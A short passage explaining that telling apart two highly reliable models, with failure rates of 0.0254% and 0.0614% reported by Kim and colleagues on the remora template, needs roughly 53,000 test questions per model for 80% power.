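Telling two very reliable models apart takes a much larger test. Kim and colleagues estimated failure rates of 0.0254% and 0.0614% for two small models on the remora template. At those rates, random testing would need roughly 53,000 questions per model to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference, if the models' failures are independent.
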